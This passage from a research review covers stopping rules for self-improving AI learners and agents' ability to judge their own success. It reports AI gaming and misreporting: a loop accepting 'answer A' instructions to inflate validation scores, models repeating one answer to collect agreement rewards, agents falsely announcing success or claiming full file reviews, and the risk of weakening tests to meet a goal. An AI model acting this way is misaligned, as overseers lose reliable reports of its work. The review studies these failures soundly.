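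None of the differences between the last two rows is statistically significant, but stopping early may still have done harm. OfficeQA had only 172 unseen tasks, and the results are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 9 points to a gain of about 6. On GSM8K, the version kept was also 1.6 and 1.2 points worse when Yin and colleagues used two other models. All three differences are in the same direction, so early stopping probably lost about a point on this benchmark. Whether that is a good exchange for about a tenth of the computation depends on what the system will do next.

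The detector didn't stop every run early. It raised no alarm on SpreadsheetBench, where validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11. On SearchQA, it raised an alarm in round 12 with the model Qwen3-32B, which improved for longer.

On the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, the system made a real improvement early on and then little progress for many rounds. In round 16, it accepted instructions to answer "A" without reasoning, which raised the validation score because "A" was the right answer unusually often. The detector had raised its alarm in round 8 and kept the version from round 1, so a system that stopped at the alarm would never have accepted those instructions.

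### What the detector can miss

With a threshold of 20, if proposals remain worthwhile throughout, the detector runs for at least 20 rounds on average before it wrongly raises an alarm. This guarantee is weaker than a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm during a run. Each stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, but a 40-round run has 40 stakes, so restarting the stakes partly brings back the problem of repeated testing. If false alarms had a constant 1-in-20 chance in every round, the average wait would be exactly 20 rounds, which meets the guarantee, yet 87% of 40-round runs would stop too early.

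A higher threshold fixes this for a run of known length. With a threshold of 800, each of the 40 stakes has at most a 1-in-800 chance of a false alarm, so the whole run has at most a 5% chance. In the example with 200 unchanged tasks per round, the alarm would take nine rounds instead of four. The delay may be smaller in practice, since Yin and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 100 delayed the alarm by no more than one round on SearchQA and GSM8K.

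Small validation sets slow the detector much more. With 24 tasks, as in OfficeQA, and λ at 0.4, the detector would raise an alarm only after 32 rounds without any change. So if a learner has few test tasks, the lack of an alarm is poor evidence that it is still improving.

Most of the evidence behind the alarm on OfficeQA must have come from tasks on which the proposals did worse than the current version. The winning stake began in round 5 and reached 20 in round 8. Unchanged tasks alone could have raised it only to about 1.6 in those four rounds, even with the largest permitted bet.

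The detector averages over all proposals, including those the loop rejects. Suppose one proposal in five raises accuracy by 10 points and the others lower it by 3. The average proposal then lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, so by the detector's definition, learning is no longer worthwhile. But a loop that accepts only the good proposals gains an average of 2 points per round, twice the minimum. A learner with occasional good ideas and reliable tests could therefore stop much too early.

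Yin and colleagues also assume that a stall will continue. The detector responds the same way to a permanent plateau and to a pause before a new improvement, as in grokking. The risk of stopping too early is greatest for a learner that has to try many approaches before one works, because the failed attempts count as evidence that it should stop.

The LiveMath result also depended on timing. The detector stopped because real gains had ended long before the system found the trick of answering "A", not because it detected the trick. If the system had found the trick in round 3, the detector would have counted it as progress. LiveMath had 18 validation tasks, so if the trick had turned six wrong answers into right ones, it would have cut every current stake to about a twentieth. Further gains would then have been hard to find, and the detector would probably have raised an alarm some rounds later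 and kept the version with the trick as the last worthwhile improvement.

### Why training on one's own work can do harm

An agent that edits its instructions can easily go back to an old version, but a model that trains on its own answers changes its weights, and more training may not undo the damage. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems, rewarding it when its code passed the tests. In a single long run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and fell almost to zero by step 200. When Lin resumed training from saved versions for another 20 steps, the one from step 50 ended at 81% and the one from step 150 ended at zero.

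The reward came from running the code, so the learner could have seen the decline in its own score. Lin tried a stopping rule in a chain of ten short training periods. After each period, the learner returned to the version with the highest success rate, and the next period lasted three steps longer than the learner had taken to reach that version, within set limits. The average final success rate was 22.2% with the rule and 11.8% without it, but there were only three runs with the rule and five without, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The untrained model scored 25%, so the rule seems mainly to have reduced the decline caused by training.

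The rule also failed badly in one of three runs with a different training method. In the last period, the success rate peaked at 35% and ended at zero. The rule bases the length of each period on the previous period, so it can't adjust when a collapse comes sooner than before. Saving the best version from the last period, instead of the final version, would have avoided most of the loss.

#### Rewarding agreement

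A learner without an answer key or tests has to judge its own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the most common one. This works at first because the most common answer is more likely to be right than a single attempt. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained with the correct answers.

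On the third set, which was harder, accuracy on separate problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell. At the same time, the model's reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is ideal under such a reward, because identical answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found the same behaviour in a smaller model trained on science questions. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward. A learner that measured its mastery by this reward would have given itself a perfect score despite answering incorrectly.

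#### Losing noise and then losing knowledge

Performance can rise and then fall during self-training even when the learner isn't exploiting its reward. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyse linear regression, which is much simpler and lets them calculate the error exactly. The first model learns from noisy data, and each later model learns only from the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs. There are more features than examples, so each new model can capture only part of what its predecessor learned.

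What it fails to capture includes both noise and real knowledge. In the simplest version, the real pattern lies along one direction in which the inputs vary by a factor *s* more than in the others. Let τ be the ratio of features to examples, minus 1, and let the pattern have size 1. After *t* rounds, the error from lost knowledge is

*s*(1 − (*s*/(*s* + τ))^(*t*+1))²,

which grows with every round. The error from noise shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 + τ per round at first, and eventually approaches zero. The table applies the formulas with *s* = 25, τ = 1 and an initial noise variance of 1. The figures are rounded.

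| Round | Error from noise | Error from lost knowledge | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.10 | 1.18 |

The best time to stop is after two rounds, and by round 5 the learner is worse than when it began. If the initial noise variance is 4, the best time is after three rounds, because there is more noise to remove. Wu and colleagues also give a way to estimate the best stopping time from the data. Their proofs show that performance can rise and then fall even without a faulty reward, but they don't cover language models, which choose their own questions and learn in more complicated ways.

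#### Running out of useful exercises

In self-play, one model often writes questions and another answers them. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a system of this kind that typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, in *R-Diverse*. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but only within the same batch. The question-writer can therefore return to old questions in later rounds, or write differently worded problems that need the same calculation, such as one about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels. During training, the penalty kept falling, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied, but the skills needed to answer them became more repetitive.

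Li and colleagues' system translates each question into a short program that would solve it, compares these programs instead of the wording, and stores questions from earlier rounds. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five. A plateau in self-play can therefore mean that the exercises have run out, and a learner that stopped there would miss further gains.

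Which exercises enter training may matter more than how the learner scores them. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared seven combinations of rewards and filters on each of two tasks, one of which was predicting the output of Python programs. Removing the filter on self-made exercises caused an irreversible collapse under every reward design. When the answering model had only an internal reward, giving the question-writer access to correct answers sped up the collapse.

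### Measuring whether a round contains anything new

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose to stop self-play when a round's questions and answers contain almost nothing new. After each round, they train a small language model, *M*, on the text of that round. The model then measures how surprising any piece of text *x* is, as the average over its tokens of the negative logarithm of each token's predicted probability:

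ℓ(*x*) = −(1/|*x*|) ∑ₖ log *M*(*x*ₖ | earlier tokens).

Here |*x*| is the number of tokens. The **learnable information gain** of round *t* is

*C*ₜ = (average ℓ in round *t*) − (average ℓ in round *t* − 1),

where *M* has learned from round *t* − 1 in both terms. If the two rounds contain the same mixture of text, *C*ₜ is zero. Training stops when *C*ₜ stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

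Suppose 70% of last round's exercises were algebra and 30% were geometry, and treat each exercise as a single token. A perfectly fitted model gives algebra a surprise of −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and geometry a surprise of 1.20, for an average of 0.61. If half of the next round is geometry, the average rises to 0.78 and *C*ₜ is 0.17. If a tenth is geometry, the average falls to 0.44 and *C*ₜ is −0.17. The mixture shifts by 20 percentage points in both cases, but only the shift towards geometry, the rarer subject, counts as a gain. In general, with a perfectly fitted model, *C*ₜ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rounds plus the change in entropy, a measure of how varied the text is.

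Wang and colleagues first followed a 15-round run with a model of 4 billion parameters. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy on separate mathematics problems peaked at 43% in round 4, then fell to 29% by round 15. Researchers commonly monitor the spread of rewards, the randomness of the model's choices, and two measures of how varied its wording is, but none of these four signals gave a clear warning. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight tries also fell, from 75.4% at the accuracy peak to 55.6% at the end. Wang and colleagues marked answers in this run against the correct ones, so faulty marking doesn't explain the decline.

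The same pattern appeared with five other training methods. In each case, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The table shows the average accuracy, across all six runs, of the version each stopping rule would have kept.

| Version kept | Average accuracy | Average round |
|---|---|---|
| The last one | 39.0% | 15 |
| The one at which the information-gain rule stops | 46.3% | 6.3 |
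| The best one before accuracy on validation problems fails to improve for two rounds | 47.0% | 7.7 |
| The one with the best test result | 47.2% | 7.7 |

Stopping based on validation accuracy worked slightly better than the new rule in five of the six runs and equally well in the other. Shafayat and colleagues likewise report that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to find the peak. The information-gain rule is therefore most useful when no such answers exist. In the same runs, the accuracy of Li and colleagues' system peaked at 49.9% in round 8, slightly above R-Zero's peak of 48.7% in round 9, then fell to 45.5% by round 15. Its more varied exercises didn't prevent the decline.

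The rule worked with another family of models and on programming tasks, but it needs a suitable small model for comparison. When the loop switched from mathematics to programming and the small model had been trained only on mathematics, the warning came two rounds after the peak. Training the small model on the first round of programming exercises restored the early warning.

#### New text can be wrong

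The information gain depends only on the text, so it can't show whether the answers are right. When Shafayat and colleagues' model began to write nearly random text, a small model trained on its earlier answers would have assigned that text a very low probability, so the gain would probably have jumped just as the larger model's skill collapsed. It would have fallen again only after the small model had trained on a round of that text.

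Even correct text can be new to a model without teaching it anything. An exercise about cars and wheels may surprise a model that has only seen the same calculation in exercises about chickens and rabbits. Wang and colleagues checked that differences in length and formatting didn't explain their results, but these checks don't rule out that new stories around old problems did.

Familiar text can also still be useful. Wang and colleagues prove that a loop with no outside signal can't increase the information a model holds about the skill it is trying to learn. But practice can make the model more reliable at using information it already holds, so accuracy can rise while the amount of information stays the same or falls. A lack of new text therefore doesn't prove that further practice is useless.

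When Wang and colleagues let the learner continue with exercises from outside the loop, they accept that novelty isn't enough. They train one small model on the learner's right answers and another on its wrong ones, then choose new exercises that resemble the wrong ones more than the right ones. This raised the average mathematics score from 53.6% to 55.7%. So the learner could still improve after the stopping rule ended its self-play, just as Choi and colleagues' coding model could still learn from bugs made by people and other models. But Wang and colleagues' system counts an answer as right if it matches the learner's most common answer. A mistake that the learner makes consistently would therefore be counted as right, and the search for weaknesses would miss it.

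## Experiments on whether AI agents know when they have succeeded

Wang and colleagues' learner checked its work against the answer it gave most often. Many tasks have no most common answer, because correct answers can differ as much as two working repairs of the same program that share almost no code. On such tasks, a learner has to estimate for itself whether it has succeeded. Researchers can test these estimates by asking an agent for a probability of success and then checking its work.

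An agent's confidence estimates can have poor calibration or poor discrimination. **Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and the calibration error is the average gap between them. **Discrimination** is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

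An agent that succeeds on 30% of its tasks and assigns each one a 30% probability of success has perfect calibration but no discrimination. An agent that assigns 95% to every task it succeeds on and 90% to every task it fails has perfect discrimination, but it would still go ahead with every task unless the threshold for proceeding was above 90%.

### Predictions before starting

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, because otherwise a model might solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The Claude family was the only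 one in which more capable models did better on both measures.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. If the model accepted a contract, it gained $1 for a working program and lost $1 for a faulty one. It could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

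Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. Their discrimination improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts.

Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks but can do only 70% of them, and estimates 60% on the rest but can do only 30%. The break-even probability is 50%, so it accepts every task and earns nothing overall. If it lowers every estimate by 20 percentage points, it declines the second group and earns an average of 20 cents per task offered, even though it still ranks the tasks in the same order.

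The models' decisions were close to what expected-utility theory recommends, given their own estimates. But those estimates stayed too high in every model, even after repeated failures.

A much harder test gave a similar result. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine conjectures (10%). The estimates had an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved three of the eight conjectures it had rated at 80–89%, and two of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%. A mathematician could have used the estimates to decide which conjectures to try first, but they were too high to show whether a proof was likely.

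### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected agents to judge their chances of success better as they became familiar with a task. They tested this with ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 real software problems. Each model gave a new estimate of its chances after every tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. After finishing, four of the ten models were significantly better at telling the problems they had solved from those they had failed than they had been after their first step. The models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

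In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77% and a success rate of 31%. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still about twice the success rate.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates of an agent's chance of success made before, during and after its work on 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, made each estimate. It saw the task and the existing code before the work, the steps taken so far during the work, and the finished change afterwards. In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

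| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The agents' confidence fell during the work about as much on tasks they went on to solve as on those they failed, so the drop is little evidence that they were becoming aware of failure. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and 38 on those it failed. A rule that abandoned tasks when confidence dropped would have ended successful attempts as well as failed ones.

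Seeing the finished change didn't help either. Discrimination was slightly worse after the work than before for all three models, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. For one change to a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of a setting without outside documentation. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a neat patch, but the patch failed.

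Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but not always for the same reason. With GPT, it lowered confidence by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the agent became less confident overall but no better at telling successes from failures. A standard statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. With Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests that the search found real faults, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

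Asking several models wouldn't have solved the problem. Before the work began, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. However, the agents making the estimates could only read code, not run it. An agent that can test its own work has better evidence, at least if its tests cover what matters.

### Reaching the goal and reporting it

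An agent has to use its estimate to decide whether to declare a task finished or keep working. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures this decision separately from the agent's work on the task. Agents in simulated houses had to find objects, switch things on or off, or move items. They saw only what was in front of them and received no message when an action worked. Each task had a step limit, and the agent was supposed to end the task with a report, such as "success" or "the lamp is on". The researchers compared this report with the true state of the house.

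One experiment tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks each. The table gives the number of tasks for five of the models. An agent gets credit for a task only if it reaches the goal and reports correctly.

| Model | Goal reached | Credit | False reports of success | Goal reached, no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 225 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 302 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 650 | 15 |
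| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 189 | 153 | 166 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 49 | 201 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and InternVL had similar overall success rates, 21% and 17%, but made opposite errors. Claude usually announced success too early, while InternVL often reached the goal and then kept moving until its steps ran out.

The overall rate hides this because it is the product of two others:

success rate = (share of goals reached) × (share of those reported correctly).

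The success rate is 25.2% × 84% for Claude and 39.9% × 44% for InternVL. A low rate can come from either factor. The rate also doesn't reflect what an agent reports when it hasn't reached the goal. An agent that falsely announces success on a failed task scores zero, the same as one that admits failure. A developer who compared only success rates could therefore pick an agent that nearly always claims to have succeeded.

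Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65–88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. These agents may have misjudged what they saw, or they may have reported success just to end the task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The right remedy also depends on which error an agent makes. Chen and colleagues recalculated the success rates as if every task had ended with a report of success. InternVL's rate would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, while Claude's would have fallen from 21.1% to 16.0%. They then reran the tasks and told the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Gemini reached more goals and reported nearly all of them correctly, so its success rate rose by 13 points. Claude made far fewer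 false reports but more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its rate rose by less than one point.

Richer feedback may reduce false claims of success but not eliminate them. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled simulated robots by writing code, and could use contact readings and the results of their actions to judge whether they had finished. Three systems claimed success on 88–98% of their successful attempts, but also on 15–34% of their failed ones.

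### Whether newer models do better

Many of these models are now old, and newer ones don't all err in the same direction. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents predicted their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, and sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. A learner that stopped at a self-assessed 95% would tend to stop too early if built on GPT-5.6 Sol and too late if built on Opus 5.

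Models have become much better calibrated on ordinary questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), calibration error fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the 0.053 of the one person who took the test. But on a long task, unlike a single question, an agent has many chances to go wrong after it has estimated its chance of success.

More capable models also seem to be less overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13–15 points, and two small models by 22–24 and 38–41 points. The differences partly reflect how often each model succeeds. If a model always predicts a 90% chance of success, its overconfidence shrinks as its success rate rises, even if it gets no better at telling which tasks it will complete.

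An agent can also misreport its work when the evidence is already available to it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe how thorough they had been. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't look at every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 looked at every file in 47 of 100 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 39. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had looked at everything. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) likewise classifies 69% of the unfaithful claims it studied as overstating success.

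An agent doesn't need to estimate its own ability in order to report correctly whether it opened a file, because that is recorded. Better calibration alone therefore wouldn't make its reports reliable. Anyone who has to sign off on the work needs the record as well as the agent's summary.

### Training an agent to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to estimate its chances during household tasks in a text-based game. At every step, the agent chose an action and gave its confidence, *c*, that the whole attempt would succeed. Besides the usual reward for completing the task, it received a reward based on

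1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average of this reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. With a 20% chance of success, for example, the agent can expect 0.84 if it says 20% and only 0.48 if it says 80%. Exaggeration no longer pays.

Four versions of this training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. But much of the improvement came from learning how rare success was overall. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error, even though its reports would not have distinguished successful attempts from failed ones.

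Training raised AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. This figure reflects both how well the agent recognises which tasks it tends to fail and how well it recognises which attempts at the same task are going badly. Hathidara separated the two abilities and found that the gain was mainly in recognising tasks. The trained agent could tell hard tasks from easy ones earlier, even at its first step. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no detectable improvement. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

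The training method helps explain this. The agent tried each task six times per round. If all six attempts failed, training lowered its confidence at every step of that task but gave it no successful attempt to compare with the failures. In a second game, the agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, but not over the whole attempt.

Knowing which tasks it fails helps a learner decide what to practise and what to hand to someone else. To decide whether a particular piece of work is finished, the learner has to recognise when that attempt has gone wrong, and the evidence of improvement is weakest for this ability.

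### When good judgement doesn't improve the result

Another remedy is to have a separate model judge when the agent should stop. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested this with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a small, cheap model called Jev, which chooses from a fixed list of options and gives each a probability. Jev ran when commands kept failing, when the agent seemed stuck, every ten steps, and when the agent tried to end the task. It could let the agent continue, advise it to change its approach, prompt it to check its work, or abandon the attempt.

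The experiment used 21 command-line tasks, each attempted three times under each of five arrangements. With Jev in control, an attempt cost 19% more than with no controller. The success rate was 73% in both cases, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about 11 points either way. Yet Jev judged finished work fairly well. On records from the agent's uncontrolled attempts, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.60 for a small language model on the same task.

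Vats's figures explain how both results can be true. Without a controller, the agent made 63 attempts and asked to finish 53 of them. It was right 46 times, or 87%. Jev gave these finished attempts an average probability of only 50%, and would have asked for a check on 29 of them:

| Jev's verdict | Attempts | Already correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| Check first | 29 | 23 | 6 |

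Jev put six of the seven errors in the group to check, but nearly four-fifths of the work in that group was already correct. A check helps only if the agent finds an error and fixes it. If the agent fixed half of the errors in that group, each check would add about a tenth of a successful task on average.

The other ten failures hit a time or spending limit before the agent asked to finish, so there was nothing to check. Abandoning those attempts early would have saved money, but no controller abandoned any. Jev's other advice probably also added to the expense, since attempts with Jev took more steps overall and less than half of the extra spending came after its first request for a check. A controller that chose at random, at the same kinds of moment, was about as successful as Jev, and its attempts were no more expensive than those without a controller.

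Jev's estimates were too low and the contract-takers' were too high, but in both cases a fair ranking led to poor decisions because the threshold was in the wrong place. Vats recommends thresholds that take the agent's usual success rate into account. The stakes matter too. A wrong answer in this experiment only meant a failed test. On a live system that requires 95% of answers to be correct, the attempts Jev doubted, 79% of which were correct, would not be nearly reliable enough, and checking them could be worth far more than it cost.

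### Do learners need their own metacognition?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking or learning. In a position paper, Liu and van der Schaar argue against fixed learning procedures and say that self-improving agents need metacognition of their own. They divide it into three parts: knowledge of one's abilities, the task and ways to learn; planning what to learn and how; and evaluation of how the learning is going. They call it intrinsic if the agent makes these judgements itself, and extrinsic if people build them into a fixed procedure. They believe today's agents already have many of the ingredients.

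The experiments cast the most doubt on the first part, an agent's assessment of its own abilities. Liu and van der Schaar concede that agents can't do this reliably, and add that people also make systematic errors about themselves. Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond inaccurate confidence estimates. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested 20 leading models on six benchmarks and found that their confidence mostly reflected how hard a question is for language models in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), leading models' predictions about their own behaviour matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own.

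Practice changes what a learner can do, but not other models' estimates of how hard a task is. A learner that judges itself mainly by a task's general difficulty might not notice that it has improved or started to get worse.

Liu and van der Schaar point out that a fixed self-improvement loop loses its effect when an agent's ability to produce answers outgrows its ability to check them. This objection partly applies to their alternative, an agent that runs its own loop, because that agent relies on the same checking. Suvarna and colleagues' results suggest that the two abilities can diverge. When a small model could try each task 32 times, the gap between it and GLM-5.2 in the share of tasks solved at least once fell from 17.7 to 8 points. But when both had to pick a successful attempt from the same 32, the small model was still 9.2 points behind.

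Other results favour Liu and van der Schaar's position. Gaven and colleagues' agent learned to predict its own success rate on thousands of goals, and Hathidara's agent learned which tasks it would fail. Both agents, however, learned from true outcomes that the environment supplied, and Liu and van der Schaar themselves propose using human-labelled signals to train an agent's metacognition in its early stages. The experiments support the view that an agent can acquire metacognition when its attempts are marked from outside, but they give no reason to expect metacognition to work without that marking.

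None of these studies compared an agent that controls its own learning with a fixed procedure, so the position paper's central claim remains untested. The evidence does suggest that a gradual handoff of control could begin with letting the agent choose which tasks to practise, since it can learn to recognise the ones it fails and a poor choice mostly wastes effort. Deciding when it has practised enough requires the agent to judge its own results, so that decision should rest on an outside test for longer.

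## What deployed AI agents show about who should declare the work finished

Companies already let coding agents work for hours without supervision, so they need a rule for when the work is finished. The simplest rule is to let the agent decide. Most of these agents don't train themselves, but developers' experience with them shows what happens when a system both grades its own work and decides when to stop.

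### Work declared finished too early

A large software project doesn't fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so an agent works in sessions, each starting with no memory of the one before. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reports that when an agent had only a general request, such as building a copy of claude.ai, the agent in a later session would find some features already built and declare the job done. An outside summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, says that agents often marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

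Anthropic's engineers responded by defining "finished" before the work began. In the first session, the agent expands the request into a list of more than 200 features and marks them all as failing. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, describe the later sessions in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. In each one, the agent picks a failing feature, builds it, tries it out in a browser, and marks it as passing if it works. The project is finished when every feature is passing. The list shows the agent what remains, but the agent still marks its own work, so it can pass a feature too generously.

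Agents sometimes stop early for reasons unrelated to the state of the work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks when it was close to its context limit. To deal with this, engineers started a fresh session and gave it written notes on the work so far. The behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the restarts became unnecessary.

### A second agent as judge

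Agents also mark their own work leniently. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, a 2026 Anthropic post, an engineer reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could easily see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where there is no test to pass or fail, but agents also showed poor judgement on work with checkable results. The engineer therefore had a separate agent judge the work.

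The full system has three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it. Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, then negotiates with the evaluator until the evaluator accepts the proposal. One agreement, for the level editor in a video game maker, had 27 criteria. Once the stage is built, the evaluator opens the running program in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and scores it. If any score is below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

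The engineer gave this three-agent system and a single agent the same request for a game maker. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The three-agent system produced a playable game, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the three-agent run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

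That single comparison covers only one request, and the larger system also had a planner and a much larger budget, so it doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The faults the evaluator found are better evidence of its contribution. In a later run, which took about four hours and cost $124, the generator handed over a music program in which users couldn't move clips along the timeline and the record button didn't record anything. The evaluator reported both faults.

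Early versions of the evaluator were also lenient. They found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements a person would have made differently, and rewrote its instructions, so its strictness came partly from a person. The evaluator also couldn't judge what it couldn't observe. For example, it could operate the music program but not hear the music, which the people who listened thought was poor.

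Whether the evaluator was worth its cost depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, it was unnecessary on tasks the generator could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones, as the theory of the value of information would predict. A separate evaluator also didn't keep the agent from stopping too late. In web design experiments with 5 to 15 rounds of feedback, scores generally rose, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

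### Why a second model is not human sign-off

Claude Code's goal feature offers users a simpler version of this arrangement. As Anthropic's documentation explains, the user writes a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass", and the working model starts. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far and gives one of three verdicts:

- If the condition is not yet met, the working model continues and uses the judge's reason as guidance.
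- If it is met, the goal ends.
- If the judge thinks that the condition can never be met, the goal ends and Claude Code records a failure.

The judge doesn't run commands or open files, so it can assess only what the working model has brought into the conversation. Anthropic advises users to say how the working model should prove that it has met the condition, and to name anything that mustn't change. If a user asks only for passing tests, for example, the working model could meet the condition by weakening the tests.

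VentureBeat illustrates the need for such a feature with a code migration that appeared to have succeeded, although the agent had never compiled several pieces, and nobody noticed for days. A goal that required every piece to compile could have prevented this, but only if someone had thought of that requirement beforehand.

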